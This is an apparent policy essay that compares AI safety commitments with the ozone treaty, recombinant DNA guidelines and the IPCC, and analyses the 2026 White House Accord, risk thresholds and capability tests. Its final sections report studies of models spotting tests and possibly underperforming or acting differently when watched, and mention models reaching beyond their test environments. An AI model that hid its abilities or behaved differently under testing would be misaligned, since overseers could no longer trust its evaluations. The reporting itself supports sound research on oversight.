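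Substitutes for CFCs were not ready when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. DuPont (1986) had complained that neither the market nor regulation gave it enough reason to commercialise them. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported in March 1988 that producers still expected at least five years of safety tests on the main candidates for refrigerators and car air conditioning. Governments could base their decision on promising research, and the treaty's timetable gave companies a reason to finish it.

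### Gene splicing: rules attached to research money

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. They can put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. In the early 1970s some of the scientists doing this worried that they might create a new disease, partly because they were using *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers worldwide to put off certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, California, to decide what to do next.

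In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported that the participants agreed most work on recombinant DNA should go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. They sorted experiments into four classes, from minimal to high risk, and listed a few that nobody should yet attempt, such as cloning DNA that contained toxin genes. They admitted that they knew too little to estimate the risks accurately and called the classes "interim assignments".

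The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of this research, turned the classes into rules. Its advisory committee first met the day after the conference. Most critics who wrote in about an early draft thought it too lax, while others thought it too strict, so the committee compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. The guidelines came out in June 1976 and were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the NIH (1976).

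The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) describes four levels of laboratory, from P1, an ordinary room with open benches, to P4, a sealed facility with air locks, showers and treated exhaust air. Researchers could also use weakened bacteria, some of which needed nutrients that are scarce outside a laboratory. Like the substitutes for CFCs, these bacteria were a safer replacement, because a biologist could do much the same experiment in an organism that would probably die if it escaped.

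The scientist in charge had to assess the hazard, a committee at the university had to oversee the work, and the NIH had to refuse money to projects that did not conform. Breaking the rules could end a grant. In 1977 the NIH withheld recombinant DNA funds from a Harvard researcher who had no compliance agreement on file (The Harvard Crimson, *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds*, 1977). In a more serious case, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant genes in patients in Israel and Italy in 1980 without permission from the university or the NIH. The Departmental Appeals Board upheld a decision to withhold $162,283 from him in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340 (1982)*. The NIH also put conditions on his other grants.

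The first guidelines bound only research that the NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached the floor of either chamber, according to Talbot, an NIH official, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Talbot describes compliance by industry as voluntary, but the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that other federal agencies used their existing powers to make the few private laboratories comply. It also records an objection from the biochemist Erwin Chargaff, who thought that an agency could not properly regulate the research it paid for.

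The NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, preferred guidelines to a law partly because they were easier to revise. After a major revision in 1978, the NIH changed them about every three months. Anyone could propose a change, the public had at least 30 days to comment on it, and the committee discussed it in an open meeting. Most changes relaxed the rules, because years of experiments had revealed no harm.

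That record makes it hard to say how much the guidelines improved safety. No recombinant DNA laboratory caused an epidemic, but most of the early experiments may never have been able to cause one. The case is good evidence that scientists and officials can write specific rules quickly under uncertainty, but much weaker evidence on whether such rules would contain a real danger.

### Climate: agreement without a matching rule

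The United Nations set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess what scientists know about the climate. Bommasani describes how it reaches agreement. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau of experts chooses authors for their knowledge while balancing regions and disciplines. The authors work in three groups, covering the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. They argue until they agree, rather than voting. Where they cannot agree, they say so in standard phrases tied to ranges of probability, so a word like "likely" has a fixed meaning.

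The draft undergoes several rounds of outside review. Governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the evidence. This process is slow, but it makes the result hard for governments to disown. Critics say the search for agreement leads authors to play down extreme possibilities, because the expected outcome is easiest to agree on.

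The IPCC's reports informed the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set binding targets for developed countries, and the Paris Agreement of 2015, which aims to keep warming well below 2°C. Governments can estimate emissions in tonnes, largely from records of the fuel people burn, so measurement was not the main obstacle. But almost every country had to cut emissions, and within each country so did power stations, factories, farms and drivers. Cheap substitutes for fossil fuels were scarce in 1997. Governments also report their own emissions, and they could easily leave the agreement. Canada announced its withdrawal from Kyoto in 2011, when it was on course to miss its target, and faced no penalty.

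Sunstein (2008), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States joined the Montreal Protocol on ozone and rejected the Kyoto Protocol on climate because of the costs and benefits it expected from each. According to Sunstein, the benefits of protecting the ozone layer looked large enough to justify acting alone, while Kyoto's costs looked high and its benefits distant. Kyoto also placed no limits on developing countries, although China had become the largest emitter by the time Harvard Law School published the interview *Cass Sunstein is headed for Harvard*. In a reply to Sunstein, Daniel Magraw objected that the comparison downplays how different the two problems are and relies too heavily on cost-benefit analysis. Even so, the comparison explains why the same country accepted one treaty and rejected the other, which scientific agreement cannot explain.

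Bommasani proposed in 2025 that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should build scientific consensus on AI policy. The proposal borrows from the IPCC broad participation, long discussion instead of votes, and openness about disagreement. It suggests piloting a year-round working group, a special track for papers, and conference debates with surveys before and after. The pilots would start with technical questions on which policy already depends, such as which tests of AI models to trust and where to set the thresholds that determine which models a rule covers.

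Bommasani anticipates the objections that policy is not NeurIPS's job and that AI researchers are too divided, and answers the second by arguing that climate scientists were divided too and that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to measure it. That is plausible, and an agreed list of tests would be useful to a regulator. Two other problems are harder. The first is that the AI industry funds much of NeurIPS and supplies many of its participants, though Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this with conflict-of-interest rules. The second is that none of the pilots gives governments the role they have in the IPCC, where they help set the scope and approve the summary, so the conference might produce an agreement that no government feels bound to use. Even with decades of government support for the IPCC, emissions policy has lagged behind the science.

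### Which lessons carry over to AI?

AI has no equivalent of the eight substances listed in the ozone treaty. The most common stand-in is the computing power a developer uses to train a model, which officials can measure fairly reliably but which may be a poor guide to danger. An imperfect measure doesn't by itself make a rule unworkable. The ozone treaty's ratings were estimates, and its members promised to revise them.

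A CFC molecule, however, destroys as much ozone ten years after governments signed the ozone treaty as it did at the time, while the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that for language models it has halved about every eight months. If that rate continues, a developer will need only one sixty-fourth as much after four years, the longest gap the treaty allowed between reviews. A fixed limit on computing power would by then miss models as capable as those it was written to catch.

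The NIH's three-month cycle suits AI better than a four-year one. But the NIH was mostly removing restrictions, which researchers welcomed. Rules on AI may have to get stricter as models improve, and companies will have reasons to resist. The ozone treaty is the more useful precedent for this, because a majority could tighten the limits without every member ratifying a new treaty. An AI regulator would need to revise its rules as quickly as the NIH did and have the power to make them stricter.

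The hope of a harmless substitute carries over least well to AI. People bought CFCs to keep food cold, and destroying ozone was an unwanted side effect, so DuPont could sell them a substitute. Carbon dioxide is also a by-product. With AI, though, the dangerous ability is often what customers pay for. A model that is good at finding flaws in software helps both the programmers who fix them and the criminals who exploit them, so no company can offer a model that excels at cybersecurity but is useless for attacks. Some dangerous knowledge may be easier to separate. A model without detailed knowledge of pathogens could still serve most customers, much as weakened bacteria served most biologists.

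Open-weight AI models also differ from CFCs in how their supply can be cut off. Factories had to make new CFCs every year, so closing the factories ended the supply. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can easily keep copying it, whatever its developer later agrees to. A rule on such models therefore has to take effect before release, whereas ozone diplomats could phase out a product that was already on the market.

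Like the CFC industry, frontier AI has a few leading producers, which makes it easier to say who must act. It also means that an AI treaty could take effect only once it covered most of the industry, as the ozone treaty did, so that the first to accept it would not bear its restrictions alone.

Losing a grant would not frighten companies that raise their money from investors and customers. Governments would have to control something else the companies need, such as public contracts, advanced chips or access to a large market, much as the ozone treaty used trade. They would also have to notice when someone broke the rule. The NIH discovered that the Harvard agreement was missing only after a campaign group, the Environmental Defense Fund, asked it to investigate. There was then little to argue about, because the rule required that specific document.

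## When is a commitment specific enough to be broken?

A commitment is specific enough to be broken when an outsider with the right evidence could say, on a given day, that the company had failed to keep it.

The NIH's rule on compliance agreements, which the Harvard researcher was caught breaking, had all the parts of a commitment specific enough to be broken. It named an actor (a researcher with an NIH grant), an action (filing a compliance agreement) and an object (recombinant DNA work). The trigger was receiving the grant, the document itself was sufficient evidence, and the consequence of not having one was the loss of funds. If a company's commitment lacks only a consequence, outsiders can still tell whether the company broke it, though the company may not care. If any other part is missing, the company and its critics can argue indefinitely about whether there was a breach.

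### Eight promises and thirty questions

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and watermark AI-made audio and images. The promises were to last until regulations on the same issues took effect. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out whether the companies had kept their promises.

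The wording made this difficult. The companies had committed to "protecting children", for instance, but the three-page document contained no criteria for judging whether they had done so. The researchers therefore divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They kept the original wording for each indicator and wrote their own criteria for a yes. To earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify such a team and publish something indicating that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The whole group then settled the disagreements.

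The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, whichever of the paper's two sets of figures is used. The headline figures are an average of 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. The detailed score table has an average of 23 percent and ten zeros, only because Palantir has full marks in the table and a zero in the text.

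A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point, which doesn't prove that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and companies have a reason not to describe their defences to attackers. The researchers found no relevant evidence on weight security for Adobe. Anthropic lost the point for limiting access to weights because its published policy described access controls without specifically applying them to the weights. We can't tell from either zero whether an engineer with no good reason to open the weight files could have done so.

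Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could undermine it. But they think the companies that missed any of the three points for weight security could have published more without harming themselves, since at least one company earned each point. This is a fair reply, although disclosing a programme to detect insider threats doesn't show that the programme works.

High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92 percent on watermarking, partly because those with no audio or image models, such as Anthropic, received the points automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children by partnering with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company also did something that had the opposite effect, because the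 promise gave them no basis for weighing the two against each other.

The scorers' disagreements are some of the best evidence that the promises were vague. The two scorers initially gave the same answer in 363 of the 480 cases, or 76 percent, and the paper names ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement. It describes the agreement as substantial, but two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time. A company and its critics would probably disagree more often than two researchers who were developing the criteria together.

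Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise about the goal and about what evidence would show that a company had met it. They also recommend that commitments fit each company's role, since it makes little sense to ask for better security around model weights from a company that mostly doesn't develop models. Finally, they recommend letting the public check whether companies keep their commitments, for example through a report, six months after signing, on what the company did about each promise.

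The reporting requirement would probably help most, because a company that stayed silent would be breaking its commitment. Outsiders would no longer have to guess whether a company with nothing on its website had done nothing or had just not reported what it did. Unlike the scores, such reports could also address whether the promises changed what the companies did.

### Rewriting one promise

The 2023 promise on model weights had three parts. Companies would limit access to "those whose job function requires it", set up a "robust insider threat detection program", and keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment". The part about access is the easiest to make precise. In its original form it amounts to this:

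> The company will limit access to model weights to those whose job function requires it.

The promise names the company as the actor but makes none of its thousands of employees responsible for keeping it. The rewritten promise should name a position, such as the chief security officer. It should also specify who "those" are, because contractors and a cloud provider's engineers, as well as employees, may be able to access the files.

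The commitment needs to define more precisely which models it covers. The July 2023 text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that never took the lead could have argued that it had no obligations. When more companies signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. It would be simpler to cover every model whose weights the company has not published, including backups and unfinished versions.

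The action depends on what a job "requires", which the company decides. An outsider can't easily dispute that judgement, but can check whether the company made and recorded it. The company could keep a list of everyone with access and the reason each person needs it, with each reason approved by someone outside that person's team.

The White House said in 2023 that the companies would act "immediately". A calendar date would be better because it tells people when to check. An outside auditor could compare the list with the system's records of who had access to the files. The company could then publish how many people were on the list and how many unlisted people the auditor found, which would be of little use to a thief. Breaking the commitment should have a consequence that the company would notice, such as a delay to its next release.

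With invented dates and intervals, the promise now reads:

> From 1 March 2027, the chief security officer will keep a list of everyone, including contractors and cloud providers' staff, who can open or copy the weights of any model the company has not published. Each entry will include a reason for the access, approved by someone outside that person's team. On 1 September and 1 March each year, an outside auditor will compare the list with the access records. Within 30 days, the company will publish how many people are on the list and how many unlisted people had access. If the auditor finds that anyone unlisted had access, the company will release no new model until the auditor confirms that the company has removed that access.

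An outsider could check in a few minutes whether the company has kept this commitment. If it has published nothing by the middle of October 2027, it has broken the commitment, however careful its engineers have been.

The new version is much longer than a reader might like and covers only part of the original; it doesn't address outside hackers, for example. Rewriting "an appropriately secure environment" in the same way would take many pages, so that is better left to a technical standard like the one RAND proposed. A company could also put 3,000 people on its list, with a plausible reason for each, and still comply in full. A maximum number would prevent that, but outsiders don't know the right number, and it will differ between companies.

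### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed in 2023, did not sign the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the official text is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and that Trump published it on Truth Social. The document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

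Under the Accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers want) during training and deployment, in "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team makes sure this monitoring works and someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

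This is better than the 2023 text in one respect, because it specifies who inside the company should watch whom. But in September it had no dates, no definition of a frontier model, no description of what evidence would show compliance and no penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Trump also argued that it is very hard for an outsider to examine such complex models, even though the agreement calls for outside auditors.

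The most important gap is in the phrase "operating as intended", which is what the internal team and the external auditor have to confirm about the controls. The company decides what it intends, so if it designs a control that checks only one conversation in a million, and the control does exactly that, the auditor can truthfully report that it is operating as intended. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considered the framework a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

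One clause comes closer to something a company could visibly break. The internal controls are supposed to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The victim of a break-in may notice it and tell people. Mascellino notes that before the signing, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. If it happens again, people can reasonably ask whether the company has broken the Accord. However, the company could reply that it had the controls it promised and that they failed.

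In December, after the six companies met with the administration's AI task force, the White House published a set of deadlines, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By then the White House was naming SpaceX as the signatory in place of xAI.

| Deadline | What each company committed to | Could a stranger call a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Only if the company discloses whether it has one; an existing team might count |
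| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes, if the company says whether it has hired one |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes, if no announcement appears; the content is up to the company |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Only if the company discloses whether they exist |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is complying | Hardly, since a company can aim and miss |

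These deadlines are a real improvement. On January 1, 2027, a journalist will be able to ask each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor, and "we are working on it" will mean no. The commitment on board meetings is much weaker. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" hold them by the end of January. A company that tried to hold a meeting by then and failed would still have kept its commitment.

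The published deadlines don't cover naming the auditor, so the problem of silence from 2023 could return. Stan points out that the auditors also have no date by which they must finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive the first report in 2029 and still have met the deadline. The published terms also don't specify how independent an auditor must be or how much it must see, and these details largely determine whether an audit is worth having.

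The word "minimum" in the January deadline is also misleading, because a minimum normally means a level that everyone has to reach. These are internal standards, and the White House has not said what they must contain, so six companies could meet the deadline with six different documents. The company with the lowest standards would find it easiest to comply. The Accord does commit the companies to meeting regularly to establish standards and best practices, so a common minimum may come later.

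Small changes of wording could matter too. The September text concerned models that access systems in "unintended" ways, while the December statement uses "unexpected" instead. A company that knew its model often broke out of tests could say that another escape was unintended but not unexpected. Probably nobody chose the new word for that reason, but with no definitions and nobody to settle disputes, each company can pick the reading that suits it.

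### The case against precision

Not every promise should be as specific as the rewritten one. Lawyers distinguish between principles, which state an aim and leave the method open, and rules, which state what to do. "Keep model weights secure" is a principle, and the list of people with access is a rule. *From Principles to Rules* applies this distinction to nine safety practices for frontier AI, including the protection of model weights. It treats the two as ends of a spectrum and considers, for each practice, the most specific a requirement should be and who should fill in the details.

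Precise rules go out of date. The rewritten promise covers only people, so a company that let an AI agent copy the weights would not have to list the agent. That might have seemed a strange worry in 2023. The 2023 promises have aged in a similar way. They listed risks that companies should test for, such as help with weapons and a model's ability to copy itself. The list did not clearly include models accidentally breaking into other organisations' systems, though "the effects of system interaction and tool use" came close. Three years later, such break-ins were serious enough to get their own clause in the Accord.

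A company can also obey a precise rule without serving the rule's purpose, as with the list of 3,000 names. This is harder with a principle, because a regulator can tell the company that 3,000 people is too many even if the paperwork is in order.

Specific rules may also keep poor practices in place. Many AI safety methods are new, and developers often know more about them than officials do. If a rule specifies today's method, a company that invents a better one may have to keep using the old one too, while others can defend doing nothing new by pointing out that they comply. Because voluntary promises need every signatory's agreement, the signatories may settle on whatever the least prepared of them already does. Writing that down precisely could make it look like good practice.

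For these reasons, *From Principles to Rules* recommends that policymakers start with high-level principles, have regulators closely monitor how developers follow them, and urgently build up the regulators' expertise. Requirements would then become more specific as people learned what works. This advice rests on several assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and that many safety practices are immature.

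Those assumptions fit some promises better than others. It makes sense that the Accord doesn't prescribe a method for monitoring a model's alignment during training, because that science is young and difficult. But banks and defence contractors have for decades kept lists of who can open a valuable file, and AI companies can do the same without waiting for research.

The advice also depends on having a regulator, and the Accord has none. A principle works when someone with knowledge and authority can review what a company has done and tell it to do better. Under a voluntary agreement, the company interprets the principle itself, so it gets the flexibility without the supervision. The case for vague wording is therefore much weaker for voluntary promises than for laws, which can give a regulator the job of reviewing what companies do.

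Rules can also have review dates, which address much of the worry that they will become outdated. The NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA were detailed enough to specify air locks, and the NIH changed them about every three months. The rewritten promise could include a review every six months, at which the company and its auditor would add AI agents to the list or replace the list with something better. The old text should stay in force until a new one replaces it, because otherwise the company could escape its promise by putting off the review. The company also shouldn't be able to change the text alone, because it could then amend the promise just before breaking it. Any safety framework that a company writes for itself carries this risk.

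Review dates are less effective against a company that obeys only the letter of a rule, since it can exploit one gap until the next review and then find another. It would help to include the principle alongside the rule, by stating that the list should be no longer than the work requires and having the auditor publish an opinion on whether it is. Anyone could then check the dates and totals, while the auditor would make the judgement that an outsider can't. A company with 3,000 names on its list could pass the first check but would have to justify that number to the auditor.

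Some parts of a commitment also go out of date faster than others. Security techniques may change within months, but a duty to name the person responsible, publish the current standard and report by a fixed date should last for years. Wang and colleagues suggest putting the finer details in appendices or supporting documents, so that the main text stays short and readable for the public. The Accord could then stay at two pages. The roadmaps due on 31 December would be a natural place for each company to name its auditor, give the date of the first audit report and list the standards it expects the auditor to apply.

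## Can danger be measured well enough to trigger action?

A company can keep a list of who may open its model weights regardless of what its models can do. Other protections are so costly or restrictive that companies promise them only for models that turn out to be dangerous. They can do this with an if-then commitment, a promise to take a named action if a model reaches a named threshold. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, if a developer finds that a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it will strengthen security, control how it releases the model and monitor use in real time.

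People can agree on such a promise while disagreeing about the future. Someone who doubts that AI will ever help a novice build a weapon gives up very little by promising precautions in case it does. The difficulty is deciding when the condition has been met. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, a capability threshold on what the model can do, and a risk threshold on the probability and severity of harm. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure but the poorest guide to danger. Risk is what people actually care about, but estimates of it are highly unreliable.

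### Counting compute

A common approximation for the number of operations needed to train a language model is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers the model learns, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from the result. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

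6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

This is above the European Union's line of 10²⁵, where extra legal duties begin, and below the 10²⁶ line in California's frontier AI law.

A developer knows both inputs before training starts, because it has to book the machines. A regulator can therefore ask for advance notice, which it can't do with a test that needs a finished model. Two auditors with the same records should also get nearly the same answer from the calculation.

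They could still be wrong about the danger. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a developer could match this model sixteen months later with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the European threshold. Training compute also doesn't account for ability gained after training. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which AI agents attacked a simulated company network. Letting the agents process 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, without retraining the models, improved their results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off.

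Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, conclude that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to decide which models need a closer look, but should not use it alone to decide which protections a model needs. That seems right, because some mistakes are tolerable in an initial filter. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has to do some extra testing. It is more serious to miss a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, since nobody may be obliged to test it.

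### A worked example of risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that terrorists attempt a certain kind of attack ten times a year, and that each attempt has a 0.1 percent chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. If a new model raises the chance of success to 0.5 percent, the expected number rises to 0.05 a year. The model therefore adds an expected 0.04 successful attacks a year, or one every 25 years.

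If a government decides that no model may add more than 0.001 attacks a year, safeguards must prevent at least 0.039 of the added 0.04, or 97.5 percent.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines the terms for this calculation, many of them taken from older industries. The limit of 0.001 is the risk tolerance, the most risk the decision-maker will accept. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the risk, such as a score on a test of biological skills. Its threshold here would be the score at which experts expect attackers' chance of success to reach 0.5 percent. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, and its threshold here is 97.5 percent.

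Any two of these determine the third. If the government raised its tolerance to 0.01, safeguards would need to stop only 75 percent of the added attacks. If the tolerance stayed the same and the best available safeguards stopped only 90 percent, the developer would have to keep the model less capable or persuade the government to accept more risk. Campos and colleagues say that a developer that cannot reach the required level of control must pause development.

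Other industries have explicit risk limits. US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK, according to Koessler and colleagues, a nuclear plant's risk of causing the death of a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Campos and colleagues found in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance like this. A company that releases a model still accepts some level of risk, but outsiders can't see what that level is.

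The arithmetic is easy once someone supplies the inputs. The next table changes one invented input at a time and keeps the tolerance at 0.001.

| Attempts a year | Chance of success with the model | Added attacks a year | Share that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.04 | 97.5% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.004 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0.4 | 99.75% |
| 10 | 0.11% | 0.001 | none |
| 10 | 2% | 0.19 | 99.5% |

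A plausible disagreement about one number can change the conclusion from releasing the model as it is to requiring that almost no dangerous requests get through. The control indicator is also easy to misread. A filter that blocks 97.5 percent of dangerous requests stops fewer than 97.5 percent of attacks, because attackers can ask again. If each try were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 92 percent chance of getting at least one request through.

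For cyberattacks, researchers have some data on the inputs. Anterola and colleagues started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For each of ten types of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. They calculated that public access to the most capable models of mid-2026 could add about $68 billion in annual harm. Safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of full public access to reduce that to $1 billion. The calculation resembles the invented example, and they describe its inputs as their own assumptions, chosen for illustration. They also set the benefit of AI to defenders at zero, although nearly three-quarters of the total comes from phishing and other common crimes, which they think defenders'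 AI handles best.

They declined to produce a number for biological attacks. Sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that nobody has observed how often people try them, how often they succeed or how many people would die. Experts can estimate all three, but there is no record of past attacks to correct their estimates against.

Even in cybersecurity, experts disagree most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, which matter in the table's second and third rows. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine specialists how AI would change each part of one attack scenario. The answers varied much more for quantities than for probabilities. The researchers advise against using their exact figures to make decisions yet, but publish them so that critics can identify which numbers they dispute.

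Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, suggest estimating risk in broad bands, such as powers of ten. This would be enough for some decisions. If assessors are confident that a model adds between 0.01 and 0.1 attacks a year, it exceeds a limit of 0.001 even at the bottom of the band. Bands are little help when the limit falls inside them, and that is also when a company has most reason to dispute the estimate.

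As a compromise, Koessler and colleagues propose that companies use rough risk estimates to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous without extra protection, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. Murray and colleagues object that a company which measures only capabilities can't know how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they are sufficient. I think both are right about different stages of the work. A company can use a capability test to decide when to act, but it needs at least a rough estimate of risk to decide how much to do.

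### What experts want from a threshold

The largest survey on the subject is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In autumn 2024, the researchers invited 379 experts, most of them from the OECD's network of AI specialists, and 166 took part. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 to 2, though many skipped some. The team also ran a public consultation, which drew 45 people.

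Respondents most wanted thresholds to be verifiable by outsiders, a property that averaged 1.56, the highest score in the survey. They also wanted thresholds to be future-proof (1.47), meaning frequently updated, and enforceable by governments (1.46). Having a justification (1.42) and allowing for uncertainty (1.38) scored nearly as well. Respondents cared much less about whether a threshold was a number (0.62).

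No existing threshold has all of these qualities. A compute threshold is easy to verify, but it goes out of date and its exact position is hard to justify. A risk threshold is easier to justify, but outsiders can hardly verify that a company is below it. Respondents disagreed more about whether to define any thresholds by compute than about any other statement. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against using compute to pick out models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while everyone else was in favour (0.79).

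Respondents gave their second-highest score, 1.54, to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set, and they firmly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43). If a model exceeded a risk threshold, they wanted the company to examine it further before release (1.49), but they averaged exactly zero on whether exceeding a threshold should strictly rule out release.

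These results deserve some caution because the researchers never asked whether thresholds are a good idea, and they admit that their questions may have implied that they are. Schuett also co-wrote the paper by Koessler and colleagues, and the survey answers largely match that paper's recommendations.

### Why capability tests can miss the danger

Social scientists judge a test by its validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure, and its reliability, which is whether it gives consistent results. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, applied both ideas to Anthropic's first safety framework. One of her objections was that it assessed models one at a time, although several models that each pass could be dangerous in combination. Another was that testers who try to provoke dangerous behaviour may be less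 inventive than real attackers, so a pass guarantees little.

Tests can nevertheless work. In the simulated company network, a complete attack takes 32 steps. Earlier models never completed it within the budget of 100 million tokens, but two models released in April 2026 did. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation. OpenAI's framework had a relevant threshold, so the company classed GPT-5.5 as highly capable and added safeguards. Anthropic's framework had no threshold for cyberattacks, so although its model had the stronger result, Anthropic was free to take precautions but had no if-then commitment that required them. Anterola and colleagues propose using any complete attack within that budget as a shared trigger, which both models would have set off.

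This test is unusually good because it covers the whole attack and a computer can run it repeatedly. Most tests have at least one of three weaknesses.

Models can often tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Their scores were equivalent to picking out the test from a pair of records, one of each kind, 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model in each company's family did best. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, and a capability trigger would then fail to go off.

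Evidence is mixed on whether models that recognise a test act differently because of it. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots on hazardous tasks. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 percent of the runs where its written reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39 percent of its other runs. But the model may have suspected a test more often in the most obviously dangerous tasks, which could explain the difference. In one run it reasoned that it was in a simulated test, guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers added such suspicions to models' reasoning or removed them. In one experiment this changed the rate of covert behaviour, but in another it barely changed the models' answers.

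*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) sensibly concludes that companies should narrow their claims. If a model behaves well in a test it could recognise as a test, the company has learned only how it behaves in tests of that kind. The company needs further evidence, such as monitoring of real use, before it can claim that the model also behaves well in ordinary conversations.

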